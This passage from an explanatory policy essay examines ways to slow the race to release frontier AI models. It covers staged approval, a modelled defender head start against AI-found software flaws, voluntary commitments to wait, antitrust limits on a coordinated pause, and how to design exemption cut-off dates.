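British financial regulators introduced a similar scheme in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it. The limited release of GPT-5.6 in the US also looked like a first stage, although officials were choosing the customers and had published no criteria for a second stage.

The model has only one developer, so it can't show how two-stage approval would affect a race. Alder and Birch might compete to enter the test first. But if approval depends on the results, a developer that submits a poor AI system gains little by entering early. The model also measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who exaggerates the danger will look right by definition. If a release is irreversible, as with open weights, there is no test stage, and the regulator can only allow the release or forbid it.

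An earlier version with the same title (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own. The newer version combines them.

### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* asks how long a developer should give defenders access to a new model before releasing it to the public, and therefore to attackers. Defenders must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and build an attack. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what flaw it fixes.

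The model runs in weekly rounds, and attackers and defenders succeed at each step with some probability. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so five AI "experts", all run on GPT-5.1, estimated them from test results. They gave Claude Mythos Preview a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning it into an attack. For defenders, they gave it a 31% chance of writing a repair and a 37% chance of testing that repair successfully. The installation rate comes from industry data, in which companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw.

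At these rates, if both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an attack and a defender needs about ten to ship a repair. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs almost twelve weeks, so the defender usually finishes first. These averages leave out attackers who learn from the repair. Giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help defenders much and makes attacks more frequent.

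The best head start to give defenders with Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, when the two sides are fighting over two flaws, and 12 rounds, or 84 days, when there is only one. When the calculation was repeated with the experts' estimates varied at random, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. In practice, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found.

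The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of days, which depends on how much a week's delay costs the developer. *The Oracle's Gambit* had no data on this weekly cost, so it assumed a twentieth of the damage an attack does in a week when the flaw is completely unrepaired. At the market rates used earlier for US reviews, withholding a model for 168 days would cost the developer about 44% of the model's lifetime revenue, minus whatever early users pay.

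The model also leaves out competing laboratories. If Birch publishes an equally capable model after six weeks, attackers can use that one, and Alder's remaining 18 weeks of waiting protect nobody. A long head start therefore needs either a large technical lead or an agreement with rivals. It still costs the developer less than a complete ban, because the developer can sell to hospitals, banks and software companies in the meantime.

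### Can developers simply promise to wait?

In Qi's model, promises work almost as well as the best standard if everyone can see when a developer breaks its promise and that developer faces a penalty. Without a penalty, developers ignore their promises and race.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival's weren't comparable. The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can do the same damage with another. It might also discourage Birch from cutting corners, since Birch would know that Alder could follow. But OpenAI decides what counts as comparable. If every developer has the same clause, one careless release, or one that a rival wrongly judges careless, can lead them all to lower their standards in turn.

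In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody. Qi says this directly confirms that commitments unravel under competition.

Qi's equations imply that when there are only two developers, one of them can end the rush by committing alone to a delay, and lose nothing by doing so. Suppose Alder makes a binding promise not to release before 2.40. Birch no longer has to race, so it can wait and release a good model just before Alder does. Alder then earns what a follower earns, which is the same as it would have earned in the race.

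If one of three developers holds back, the other two still race each other, so Anthropic's argument is much stronger when there are several rivals. Its original promise depended on the state of its safety measures, not on a date, so competitors would have found it harder to rely on.

### Permission to coordinate

If one company can't stop the race alone, several could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

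*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports the most specific request, made on 12 September, when Amodei asked Washington to mediate safety talks between competitors or narrowly permit them. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop work. He also promised to give outside evaluators desks, company laptops and almost the same access as Anthropic's risk staff, and to let them publish what they find. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

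The evaluators may matter more than the waiver, because an evaluator inside Alder could tell Birch whether an early launch was a breach or the model was ready.

Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The suit makes the legal risk Amodei described look real, though it doesn't prove that an agreement existed.

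Critics doubt that a waiver is needed and question the motives for requesting one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning, and asks why the industry should police itself. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already lets developers do more together than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

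A safety pact is hard to tell from a cartel by its profits. In Qi's example, two developers that agree to wait both earn more, and society gains too. The terms of the agreement are a better guide. Alder and Birch could agree not to release any model that fails a particular hacking test, without discussing prices or launch dates. Each would still have a reason to pass the test before the other. An agreement on dates removes that reason, and it could protect a slow company from competition with a faster one whose model is already safe.

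*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower proposal, a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to let laboratories share information about threats. The bill would help them warn each other about an attack, but it wouldn't obviously let them agree to delay releases.

### Exemptions that don't reward a rush

Lawmakers can also remove a reason to hurry by changing who is exempt from a new rule. Suppose the government proposed the law from the earlier example on 1 March. The law requires three months of testing from 1 September, and Alder has a model ready on 28 August.

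| Who is exempt | What Alder gains by launching on 28 August |
| --- | --- |
| Models on sale before 1 September | It never has to take the test |
| Models on sale before 1 March | Four days of sales, then it must stop until it passes |
| Models on sale before 1 September, but only for a year | It can take the test while selling the model |
| Nobody, because the duty applies to continued sale | Four days of sales, then it must stop until it passes |

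A cut-off at the date of proposal works because companies can no longer qualify by the time they read the bill. It would have removed the reward for rushing to develop wetlands in North Carolina. Companies that hear rumours of a bill may still hurry, but they would have to act without knowing its terms.

The main objection to an early cut-off is that it creates legal uncertainty. A company that launches in April obeys every law in force, but has to plan around a bill that legislators may rewrite or reject. A government could discourage launches for months by proposing a rule it never passes. Lawmakers can limit the damage by applying the rule only to sales made after it takes effect, and by cancelling the early cut-off if the bill doesn't pass within a year.

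Putting an expiry date on an exemption reduces the incentive to release early when the rule adds running costs. The hiring vendor that saved €3 million under the EU's open-ended exemption would save only €300,000 if the exemption ended after a year. An expiry date does little when the rule imposes a compulsory delay before launch, because a frontier model earns most of its money within a year. A one-year exemption would therefore still give Alder nearly all the benefit it sought from releasing early.

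Tying duties to continued sale applies them to old and new models alike, so developers can't avoid them by launching early. This harms existing customers, such as a hospital that loses its software on 1 September. The law could let those customers keep the old version for a year while forbidding Alder to sign up new customers. This approach doesn't work for open weights, because a developer that has already published them has nothing left to sell. An early cut-off, combined with duties on the companies that host the model, is more useful there.

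All these designs delay some useful models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, mocked the pre-release testing that Amodei supports as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

In Choi and colleagues' model, with D = 12, C = 2 and a perfect test that takes one period, delaying a release for testing benefits society only if the AI model has more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. At a 10% risk, the delay leaves society worse off by 1.5, half the value of using a safe model for one period. At a 22% risk, it leaves society better off by 0.3. A compulsory test for every model would therefore do more harm than good for those with a risk below 20%. The two-stage approval avoids this by letting low-risk models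 skip the test, but officials then have to judge the risk before they have test results.
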